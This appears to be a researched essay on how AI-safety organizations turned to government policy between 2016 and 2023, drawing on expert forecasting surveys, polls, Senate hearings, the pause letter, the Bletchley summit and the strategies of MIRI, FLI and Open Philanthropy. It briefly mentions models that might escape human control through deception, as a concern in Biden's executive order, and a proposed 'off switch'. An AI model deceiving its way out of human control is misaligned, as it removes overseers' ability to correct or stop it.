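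| Year of survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 (9 years away) | 2061 (45 years away) | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 (7 years away) | 2060 (38 years away) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 (4 years away) | 2047 (24 years away) | 2116 |

The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. Answers still depended heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents asked for the chance of HLMI by given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level put it 17 years away. But even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 figure of 37, so the wording cannot account for the shift. The latest survey covered six publication venues, up from two, but respondents from the original two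 gave very similar answers.

Researchers also gave a higher chance of HLMI within ten years. The published figures do not include this estimate, but a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates puts it at roughly 11% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 22% in 2023. The average researcher's estimate about doubled in seven years, but researchers remained far from expecting HLMI within a decade. Their answers to the question about occupations still gave a date in the next century.

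In the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers on the whole shortened their timelines but did not become more worried about AI. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, in both 2016 and 2023, and the average fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, but most of that increase came before the 2022 survey.

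The survey took place months after the year's public letters about AI risk, so it can't show whether opinion moved before those letters or partly because of them. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, the median date for a general AI system fell by roughly a decade in the spring of 2022, to about 2040, and reached the early 2030s during 2023. This is some evidence about the timing, since much of the drop came before ChatGPT. But people who volunteer to forecast general AI, like the conference-goers of 2012, are probably more excited about it than most.

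### Who was willing to say so

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, was one of the fellows who answered Etzioni's 2016 poll, in which nobody chose "in the next 10 years". In May 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. A few days later he estimated five to 20 years, "without much confidence". Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that July that he and other leading scientists had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might take only a few years or a couple of decades.

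These statements mattered in a way that an average of confidential survey answers could not, because officials knew who had made them. In 2016 a minority of researchers already expected HLMI soon, but an official had no easy way of knowing who they were, and the best-known people in the field were saying there was time. By the summer of 2023, an official could hear a short estimate from two of the most respected AI researchers, and someone at a safety organization who held the same view no longer risked looking foolish.

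This was closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had predicted. He had expected researchers to believe general AI was imminent only when a machine seemed smart to them in conversation, and he thought it would already have arrived by then. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to many people, and some leading researchers changed their minds, while most still thought general AI was still to come. As he predicted, researchers kept disagreeing. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still said that human-level AI was not close.

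## How the political openings of 2016 and 2023 differed

Some of the senators who heard Yoshua Bengio testify in July 2023 had already tried ChatGPT, whereas a senator preparing for a hearing on AI in 2016 had nothing comparable to try. Fortune (2023) reported that at a hearing in May 2023, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, played a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of that hearing, Amy Klobuchar and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street.

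### What the public had seen and feared

Americans already used AI in the earlier period. In the spring of 2015, 61% owned a smartphone or other device with voice recognition, such as Apple's Siri, according to the Monmouth University Poll. But asking Siri for the weather taught people little about how capable machines might become, and they could only watch AlphaGo play. ChatGPT, by contrast, would attempt almost any task a user could describe in words. Two months after its release, 60% of Americans had heard of products like it, according to the Monmouth University Poll (2023).

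In Monmouth's polls, 44% of Americans in 2015 and 55% in January 2023 were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The 2023 sample was small, at 805 people, but sampling error is unlikely to explain an 11-point rise. The 2023 interviews took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before that year's public letters about AI risk, so neither can have caused the rise.

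The 2015 figure may be the more surprising one, because more than two fifths of the public already had some fear of extinction although no organization had campaigned to make them afraid. Officials may have underestimated this fear because they mostly knew people with degrees. Only 28% of college graduates were worried in 2015, compared with 54% of people who had not studied beyond high school.

Americans' awareness of AI grew far more than their opinions of it changed. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% to 35%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who expected it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. In 2023, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing, so familiarity does not obviously explain the extra worry.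 But it did mean that politicians who raised the subject no longer had to explain what it was.

In 2023, 55% of respondents favored a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% opposed one. Support was 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. The pollsters did not ask this question in their 2015 poll, although Sam Altman had proposed a new AI agency weeks before it.

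### Congress and the voters

The number of bills in Congress that mention artificial intelligence rose from one in 2015 to 134 in 2021, then fell to 88 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. It reached 181 in 2023, according to the report's 2024 edition. Much of the growth therefore came before ChatGPT was released.

Few of the bills that Stanford HAI describes concerned losing control of AI. Typical bills in 2023 would have required training for federal managers in using AI or a study of which jobs it might create. One bill closer to the safety organizations' concerns would have required health officials to assess whether AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. Congress passed only one of the 181 bills, after passing nine in 2022. Federal agencies issued 25 regulations that mentioned AI in 2023, up from one in 2016, but only four of the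 25 were mainly about AI.

Two hearings make the difference in what senators wanted clearer. Ted Cruz's opening statement in November 2016 covered economic growth, health care, privacy and the danger of losing the lead to China, but did not mention extinction (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). Senators at that hearing seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation, according to *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), a report from CRA, an association of computing researchers. OpenAI's witness, Greg Brockman, gave them little reason to change their focus, telling them that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades" (*Statement of Greg Brockman*).

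In May 2023 Altman represented the same company, OpenAI, at a Senate hearing, and senators said they were eager to regulate it. The law firm Pillsbury named four who supported a federal AI agency, including the Republican Lindsey Graham. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Durbin also explained why he had changed his mind. In the 1990s, Congress had shielded online platforms from most liability for what their users posted, to help a young industry grow. In his view, the results included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales, and he did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. Few politicians had drawn this lesson from social media in 2016. That lesson would have made senators more willing to regulate chatbots even if nobody had changed their forecast of when advanced AI would arrive.

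Elections mattered less than one might expect in either period. In August 2016, Alabama Public Radio's *Presidential Campaigns Are Talking Around The Robot In The Room* pointed out that Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were arguing about taxes and trade while ignoring robots and AI, even as a threat to jobs. Clinton had been thinking about AI in private, though. In her 2017 memoir, *What Happened*, she wrote that every visit to Silicon Valley during the campaign left her more alarmed about it, and she cited the warnings of Musk, Altman, Gates and Hawking. She wrote that her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and that maybe she should have.

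Elite attention to AI risk had reached Hillary Clinton, the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but her campaign saw the subject as a liability. She wrote about this after she lost, when it was easy to regret things left unsaid. Her worries were also partly about jobs. Manning notes in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'* that she feared self-driving cars would displace millions of truckers and taxi drivers.

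If Clinton had won, she might not have done much about AI at first. According to The Verge's *Hillary Clinton says America is ‘totally unprepared’ for the impact of AI* (2017), she said in November 2017 that she had wanted to set up a "blue ribbon commission" on AI policy if she became president, but she named no specific measures. Her administration would have begun by asking experts what to do, as Obama's had just done.

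AI risk was not a vote winner in 2023 either. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, points out that people tell pollsters they support safety rules when asked, but don't list AI among the issues they care about most. He could think of no notable Democrat who had campaigned on the party's record on AI regulation. The politicians who acted in 2023 must have had reasons other than winning votes.

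### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, independent audits, and liability for harm. FLI quoted the Asilomar principle that people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said nobody was doing so. It had collected signatures for that principle six years earlier, and was now asking governments to enforce something like it.

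The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) stressed that the proposed pause would not stop AI research in general or affect products already on sale, but no leading laboratory paused.

On May 16 Altman asked the Senate for binding rules. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he said that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial capability threshold. Companies would have to test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results. A wide range of experts would keep the safety standards up to date.

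Six days later, he and two co-founders went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They wanted an international authority to oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. It could inspect AI systems, restrict how companies used them and require audits, and it would concentrate on existential risk. They wanted no licenses or audits for projects below that level. This would have exempted most of OpenAI's smaller competitors, but critics still suspected OpenAI of asking for rules that only large companies could meet.

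On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it. It asked for no particular measure, so it was vaguer than FLI's 2015 letter, which had at least requested research. But the statement used the word "extinction", which the 2015 letter had avoided, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

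In response, the White House announced on July 21 that seven companies had made voluntary commitments to test their systems before release, share information about risks, and tell people when content came from AI. President Biden's executive order of October 30 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used, to tell the government about the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. They did not need permission to train or release it. These rules were very close to the first stage of Altman's 2015 plan.

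The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a nonbinding declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, the first of its kind according to Stanford HAI, and the United States announced its own. In December, European lawmakers reached a deal on the EU's AI Act, a binding law they had been working on since well before ChatGPT.

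### Extinction as a matter for officials

Some of the Obama officials who concluded that fears of extinction should have little impact on policy may have been more worried than that suggests. Megan Smith signed the letter calling human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. A year later, after she had left the government, she thought Musk might be right about the danger, according to Shen (2017), in *Former U.S. CTO*. An official could believe the danger was possible without thinking their own office should act on it.

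In 2023 some governments gave offices that job. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in a speech shortly before the summit, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. Biden's order did not use the word "extinction", but the models it required companies to report included those that might escape human control through deception and those that might help people make weapons or attack computer networks. Most of the order dealt with other issues, such as privacy, civil rights and competition.

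A government could take the risk of extinction seriously without committing to regulate AI. In the same speech, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. Carrick Flynn had given nearly the same reason for caution in 2017. But Sunak had an institute that could start testing models while he waited, which the field Flynn described did not have.

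### What the safety organizations could offer

The AI safety field spent about $6.6 million in 2016. In 2023 its three largest regular funders, including Open Philanthropy, spent about $80 million, and AI companies spent perhaps another $32 million on their safety teams. The estimates for the two years count slightly different things, but the field had clearly grown more than tenfold. FLI's finances changed even more, because in 2021 it received a cryptocurrency gift worth about $665 million.

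By 2023 the field also had people who understood government, many of them at the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy had funded. In its post about superintelligence, which called for international inspection, OpenAI thanked Miles Brundage, formerly of FHI, and Helen Toner of the Georgetown center. They may not have agreed with every line, but people from the safety organizations were now helping with a policy proposal. Eight years earlier, those organizations had not pursued Altman's.

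Some of the field's contacts were even closer to the decisions. Jason Matheny, who had led the Georgetown center, worked in the Biden White House and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research group that received money from Open Philanthropy. That December, *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped draft the executive order. In Britain, according to Leicht, repeated meetings between Sunak and prominent safety advocates led to both the institute and the summit.

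Leicht thinks these meetings worked because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Few people could, and those who could were free to add their own recommendations. They soon lost this advantage because politicians learned more about AI, or thought they had, and began to ask which side an expert was on.

His explanation also fits 2016, when White House officials knew less about advanced AI and publicly asked for help. The safety organizations had the same chance to influence a first impression, and they used it to recommend research.

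The proposals had improved too, partly because the technology had changed. In 2015 Altman could not say how anyone would know when his safeguards should begin. By 2023 researchers had learned that models generally became more capable when trained with more computing power, so a government could set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training at that scale takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Altman told the senators that few companies could supply the chips, and that American power over those companies made international standards more workable than they sounded.

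Evaluations, which test a model for particular dangerous abilities, gave regulators something to require once a model crossed the threshold. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center ran preliminary tests of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. In 2016 there was no general-purpose system to test, and an official who wanted to set a threshold in computing operations would not have known what number to choose.

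None of these proposals was finished. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published days after Altman's testimony, argued that his licensing plan "isn't ready for prime time". Congress was also unprepared. Someone who had worked there for three years complained in Tech Policy Press that lawmakers "started from scratch" on AI, although they already had dozens of relevant proposals.

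### Whether 2016 was a policy window

In Kingdon's account, advocates can use a policy window only if they already have a solution to promote. In 2016, AI risk was getting attention, but advocates mostly had no such solution. Officials saw a problem but did not think it called for new policies. The only detailed plan for regulating advanced AI was Altman's, and nobody was promoting it.

Political conditions were also unfavorable. Obama had eight months left in office when the workshops began. Neither candidate to succeed him was talking about AI, and the senators who took an interest in it wanted fewer rules.

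The safety organizations did have an opening for a smaller request, though. They got the recommendation on research they had asked for, and they might also have obtained a stronger recommendation on reporting.

Obama could even have required companies to report on advanced AI without a new law from Congress. Biden's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that was also available in 2016. An Obama rule would probably not have lasted. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he could have done the same to an Obama order in January 2017. But some officials and companies would have had practice with such reporting, and a later government could have started from an existing text.

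The safety organizations were partly responsible for the lack of a political opening. They could not have changed an election result or invented ChatGPT, but they could have written a proposal, so the lack of an opening does not fully explain why they stayed out of policy. If officials had rejected a draft rule from them, there would be much better evidence that nothing was possible in 2016.

The political opening in 2023 was real, but mainly for presidents and prime ministers, who could quickly sign orders, hold a summit and found institutes. Congress passed almost nothing. Writing in Tech Policy Press at the end of 2024, Leicht judged that safety groups had attempted more than the opening allowed. He thought the new institutes were their best achievement, because they built expertise in government and attracted much less opposition than binding rules did. By then, California's governor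 had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the most powerful models, and the fight over it had left an organized opposition.

The companies' enthusiasm for regulation faded as well. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to consider licenses, but in May 2025 he told it that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

| Factor | 2015–2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% (2015) | 55% |
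| Americans who had heard a lot about recent AI | 12% (2015) | 35% |
| Public experience of AI | Voice assistants, but no general-purpose product | ChatGPT; 60% had heard of products like it by January |
| Bills in Congress mentioning AI | 1 proposed (2015) | 181 proposed, 1 passed |
| Main concerns at the Senate hearing | Growth, innovation and rivalry with China | Licensing, a new agency and the mistakes made with social media |
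| Importance in elections | Clinton's staff feared she would mention it | Still a low priority for voters |
| Official view of catastrophic risk | Should have little impact on current policy | A reason for compulsory reporting in the US and a safety institute in Britain |
| Annual spending on AI safety | About $6.6 million (2016) | About $110 million |
| Governance staff | One sizable group, at Oxford and Cambridge | More than 50 people at the Georgetown center alone (2022) |
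| Proposals | Research funding; Altman's 2015 plan, which nobody promoted | Evaluations, licensing and thresholds based on computing power |
| Contacts in government | Workshops and written comments | Former colleagues in the White House; meetings with the British prime minister |
| What governments did | Published recommendations | Issued an executive order, obtained voluntary commitments and founded safety institutes |

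## What the contrast shows about the role of timeline beliefs

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, politicians became more willing to act on it, and the safety organizations acquired money, staff and proposals. Any of these changes, alone or in combination, could have produced the turn to policy. Comparing the two years more closely can't separate their effects, because all of the changes had happened by 2023. Cases in which one changed and the others stayed much the same are more useful.

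### Four explanations

If short timelines drove the turn to policy, people who in 2015 already expected advanced AI soon should have gone to governments before their colleagues. An organization that shortened its timelines should have started policy work soon afterwards and continued it for as long as its timelines stayed short, even when officials were unwelcoming.

A real political opening might have been enough to turn safety organizations toward policy, even without any change in their timelines. If that explanation is right, organizations would have asked for rules wherever officials were ready to consider them. They would have stayed away from uninterested officials even if they thought advanced AI was close, and cut back their policy work when officials lost interest.

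Or the field may simply have matured. It takes years to train policy experts and work out proposals, and funders were paying for both well before ChatGPT. If this explanation is right, we would expect governance work to have grown steadily from about 2017, without a chatbot or a Senate hearing to trigger it. We would also expect organizations to have kept working through bad political years, because they had already hired the staff.

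The remaining possibility is that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed both timeline beliefs and the politics of AI, so that policy work and belief in short timelines spread in the same months without either causing the other. If so, there should have been little policy work before the release and a great deal soon after.

All four explanations may be partly true. The timelines explanation also combines two claims, that short timelines were necessary for a policy turn and that they were enough to cause one. Timelines were mostly long in 2015–2017, so the absence of a policy turn then is evidence about the first claim but not the second. Testing the second requires a case in which someone had short timelines and faced uninterested politicians.

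### An example with invented numbers

One way to measure how strongly the missing turn to policy favors one explanation over the other is to divide the probability of that outcome under the first by its probability under the second. The numbers here are invented to show how the reasoning works.

If safety organizations would turn to policy only when they believed timelines were short, the probability that they stayed out of policy in 2016, when most people's timelines were long, might be 0.9. If a political opening was enough, and the White House's request for advice was a good one, they should probably have turned to policy, so the probability that they stayed out is only 0.3. The fact that they stayed out therefore favors the timelines explanation by 3 to 1 (0.9 / 0.3). Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would now give the timelines explanation a 75% chance.

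The figure of 0.3 assumes that the opening was good. If it was weak, even organizations that needed only a good opening would probably have stayed out of policy. Raising 0.3 to 0.8 for that reason lowers the ratio to about 1.1 to 1, and the person who started at 50% would move only to 53%. Someone who thought the opening was equally likely to be good or weak would use the average, 0.55, and get a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

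The field's immaturity weakens the inference in the same way. If hardly anyone had the staff or the proposals for a policy turn in 2016, the view that the field had to mature first also makes the absence of a turn about 90% likely. The likelihood ratio between that view and the timelines explanation is then 1 to 1, so the absence favors neither. The 2023 evidence doesn't help much to distinguish the explanations either, since they all predict a turn by then.

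How much the contrast between the two periods shows about timeline beliefs therefore depends on how good the political opportunity was in 2016. The chances of a law from Congress were poor, but the chances of something smaller, such as compulsory reports from companies, were better. Politics explains the failure to ask for reports less well than it explains the rest of the earlier episode, so beliefs about timelines, or the belief that nobody yet knew what to ask for, may have had more influence there.

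### The same politics, different timelines

People who worried about AI in 2015–2017 faced the same governments but disagreed about when superhuman AI would arrive. Altman thought it was probably decades away, yet he asked for a new regulatory agency in a blog post. This counts against the claim that short timelines were required for a turn to policy, though a blog post is much less than such a turn, and he soon put aside his letter to the government to start OpenAI.

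Musk's private email about DeepMind in early 2016 suggests that he expected less time. He did ask for regulation, as the timelines explanation predicts, but only vaguely, and he put his money into a laboratory. That choice makes sense for someone who expects little time, because if a rival may succeed within three years, a new agency may come too late, and it matters a great deal who succeeds first.

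MIRI had been alarmed for longer than either of them, and in July 2016 it advised the White House against broad regulation. It is also the period's best test of the role of timeline beliefs, because its staff changed their minds about timelines less than a year later. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff now thought general AI was more likely to arrive soon than they had previously believed. They pointed to the money and talent entering the field, the leading groups that now openly aimed at general AI, and signs that these groups could make a profit. They were also struck that AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough, which suggested that machines might need fewer breakthroughs to rival humans in other domains.

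MIRI's plans for the year included no step toward government, which counts against the idea that shorter timelines push organizations in that direction. The staff reasoned that if general AI came soon, few new groups would have time to enter the field, so the existing ones would have more influence over the outcome. MIRI therefore wanted closer ties with OpenAI and DeepMind. It also shifted its research toward systems that resembled existing machine learning, and decided to keep some new work private, partly to avoid helping anyone build general AI sooner. It directed its outreach at laboratories, other safety researchers and funders. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, cut back on broad communications to spend more time on research.

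The change in beliefs was modest. MIRI's staff still put a medium-to-high probability on nobody having built general AI by 2035, so the timelines explanation could still hold if their estimate had not become short enough to matter. But the explanation also depends on shorter timelines favoring policy work, and they may not. They make government action more urgent but less likely to arrive in time, because laws and agencies take years. The less time remains, the more sense it makes to influence the few people already building the technology. Which effect matters more depends on how fast a government can be expected to move, and therefore on politics.

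### MIRI's turn to policy

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed" and that MIRI was looking for alternatives. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. For the next year or so MIRI supported some smaller research projects, argued with other researchers about how hard the problem was, and kept looking for other plans.

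In 2021 and 2022, MIRI had short timelines, had lost faith in its main research program and was looking for something better to do, but it still did not turn to policy. This is strong evidence that short timelines were not enough, at least for MIRI.

MIRI turned in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had just become its chief executive, gave the reasons the following January. According to Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, three developments had changed the staff's minds:

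- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them expected. Bourgon wrote that "we already had short timelines", but the new models made some of the staff more pessimistic about how few further advances a dangerous system would need.
- The public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had thought they would be. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week.
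- Prominent people now took the danger seriously in public, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies.

Two of the three are about how other people were reacting. Bourgon had also attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that MIRI's new hope came from the shift in the public conversation, and that until recently it had expected much more from technical work than from an international agreement.

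Seven years after advising against broad intervention, MIRI wanted the world's major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. If they would not, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

Timelines still had something to do with MIRI's change in strategy. In the fall of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that general AI was nine years away. (The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.) MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly explains that the staff adopted the new strategy because they doubted anyone could solve the alignment problem "in time" and had more hope than before in agreements between governments. Whether there is enough time depends on how long one thinks is left, and if the staff had believed they had 50 years, they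 might well have started another research program.

Other people's timelines may have mattered more than MIRI's own. Hinton and Bengio had shortened theirs, and Bourgon thought their public statements had been pivotal in making extinction a respectable subject. If he was right, new models shortened the timelines of famous researchers, their warnings helped make officials receptive, and that receptiveness led MIRI, which had been worried all along, to turn to policy. This is a version of the view that ChatGPT and its successors changed timelines and politics together. Beliefs about timing mattered in it, but mostly those of people outside the safety organizations.

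One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new strategy in a note to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that it would achieve more by persuading decision makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years. This is similar to MIRI's own reasoning in 2017. Most MIRI researchers expected general AI within ten years, but even with such short timelines, the decision to go into policy still depended on a judgment about what governments would do.

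By May 2024, MIRI was prioritizing policy, communications and technical governance research over technical alignment research (MIRI 2024). Its charitable status limited its lobbying, so it also worked with groups that were freer to lobby.

### One organization in two capitals

The Future of Life Institute gave both kinds of reason in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Staff wrote that they assumed general AI was possible "and sooner than many expected", and that the letter could help "channel the political will" to deal with it. Taken alone, these statements fit the view that one event changed everything at once.

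But FLI was already asking for binding rules before that event. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Max Tegmark spoke by video at a European Parliament hearing on the draft AI Act, which would have exempted general-purpose AI systems. According to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), Tegmark asked lawmakers to make those systems meet the law's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Otherwise, he warned, liability would fall on the European companies that used the systems rather than the American or Chinese companies that owned them. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two lawmakers in charge of the bill, seemed to agree and said there should be as few exclusions as possible.

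In the same newsletter, FLI reported that its US policy director was asking Congress for more research funding for AI safety and ethics, and that another staff member had joined a workshop on a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. FLI was not asking Congress to regulate general-purpose AI.

FLI's beliefs about timelines can't have differed between Brussels and Washington, since this was one organization in one month. But the two legislatures were working on different things. European lawmakers were writing a law about AI, so FLI asked them to change its text. Congress was working on a bill about research and competitiveness, so FLI asked for research money. This is only one case, and FLI's Brussels staff may have had their own views, but it is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison in this history, and it favors the view that organizations ask for what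 officials are ready to consider.

It also suggests that people looking for a political opening before 2023 should look beyond Washington. In January 2022, FLI already had two policy staff working on the European Union, Brakel and Uuk, and was hiring a third, according to their *AMA*.

FLI could afford offices in both places after its cryptocurrency gift of 2021, but money can't be the whole explanation, because it had written to the European Commission about regulation in 2020. The donor, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, has since objected to how FLI spends its money, and he thinks big political campaigns on AI could backfire or lead to authoritarian outcomes. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* summarizes his account of FLI's move toward cultural and political action. He says FLI justified the change by arguing that general AI had made the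 situation different from 2021, and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. This account of FLI's reasons is secondhand and comes from a critic, but it suggests that timelines affected how hard FLI pushed after it had already entered policy.

FLI had another reason to seek regulation: AI companies had not paused when it asked them to. This reason was unrelated to timelines or the mood of politicians. When the six months ran out in September 2023, FLI called for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). On the letter's first anniversary, co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that developers had shown that their main commitment was to speed and competition, and that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside." In 2017, the Asilomar principles had left it to developers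 to cooperate. People who expect advanced AI in 2080 could also lose faith in voluntary promises after watching companies break or ignore enough of them.

### What Open Philanthropy's money shows

Open Philanthropy's explanation is the most useful because its staff choose causes by asking separately how important, neglected, and tractable a problem is, and those questions nearly separate the competing explanations.

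On importance, Berger (2024), by then the organization's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that rapid advances had led him personally to expect AI to have more transformative effects. Some of his colleagues were less surprised, having already thought such breakthroughs likely. On tractability, he pointed to the new legislation, summits and safety institutes, and to the much wider range of measures now considered possible.

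His reason on neglectedness had little to do with AI. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud, and with it a fund that had been a major supporter of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut the expected future money for such work by more than half, so each remaining dollar could be expected to achieve more than twice as much. The loss of this donor was part of the reason Open Philanthropy decided to expand this work, but it is easy to credit the decision to AI alone because ChatGPT was released the same month the fund collapsed.

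The grants suggest that the change came before 2023. Open Philanthropy's giving on catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. In 2023, the year of the supposed turn, it did not increase much, and the expansion was mostly in staff. GovAI received $3 million that May, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023), but Open Philanthropy had been funding its work for years.

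Berger says his organization was surprised by the degree of public interest in AI but not by the technology. Since 2015 it had supported people who could work on the problem, and many of those people were ready when politicians became interested. He thinks policymakers would otherwise have been slower to act. As a funder, his organization has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible because many of its grantees worked on the events of 2023.

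This was roughly what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. Its 2020 account of its governance grants opens with the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991. Two American foundations funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons, and the experts who wrote it briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication. Some of those experts helped draft the law that the senators introduced that year, and by 2013 the program it created had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy offered this only as an example of how much good policy work can do. It is also a case of experts with a usable proposal meeting politicians who suddenly needed one, and it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

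Open Philanthropy's public statements about timing changed much less than its spending did. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. In July 2024, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals for governance work, it said that AI could cause catastrophic harm "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years)" (Hazell, 2024, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*). The two statements are compatible. Neither is a full forecast, and private views at Open Philanthropy may have changed much more. But an outsider who read only these statements would not have guessed that Open Philanthropy had turned to policy between them.

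### Researchers first, then advocates

Other funders and founders were also early. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 45 organizations that do non-technical AI safety work, such as governance research and advocacy. Of these, 25 date from before 2023, and 19 of the 25 started between 2016 and 2022. They account for about 294 of the 489 people on the list. The United States had no political opening comparable to that of 2023 in those years, and most of them came before ChatGPT could have influenced anyone, so the maturity explanation fits this evidence well.

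This explanation fits advocacy groups less well. Six of the nine organizations the list classes as advocacy groups date from 2023 or later, if we count MIRI from its change of strategy, compared with only 14 of the other 36. People built research and policy institutes for years without particular encouragement from politicians, but most advocacy groups appeared only once there was an audience.

The numbers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are rough. The analyst found organizations partly with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. The list includes 25 people at one Cambridge center, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of the center's work was relevant. The founding dates are more reliable than the growth curves, which apply each group's current size to every earlier year.

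The number of people in non-technical work rose from about 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, while technical staff only doubled, from about 300 to 600. Some of the non-technical increase resulted from government action rather than the wishes of safety organizations. The British and American institutes and the European Union's AI Office, all founded in 2023 or 2024, account for 85 of the people on the list.

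### After politicians lost interest

If the policy turn depended only on a political opening, it should have collapsed when the opening closed, and in the United States the opening closed quickly. Berger (2025) judged in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that politicians already had less appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. The Senate's 2023 forums, which had greatly encouraged MIRI, had led to little. President Trump then revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The next month, at the Paris successor to the Bletchley Park summit, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Both the American and British safety institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names.

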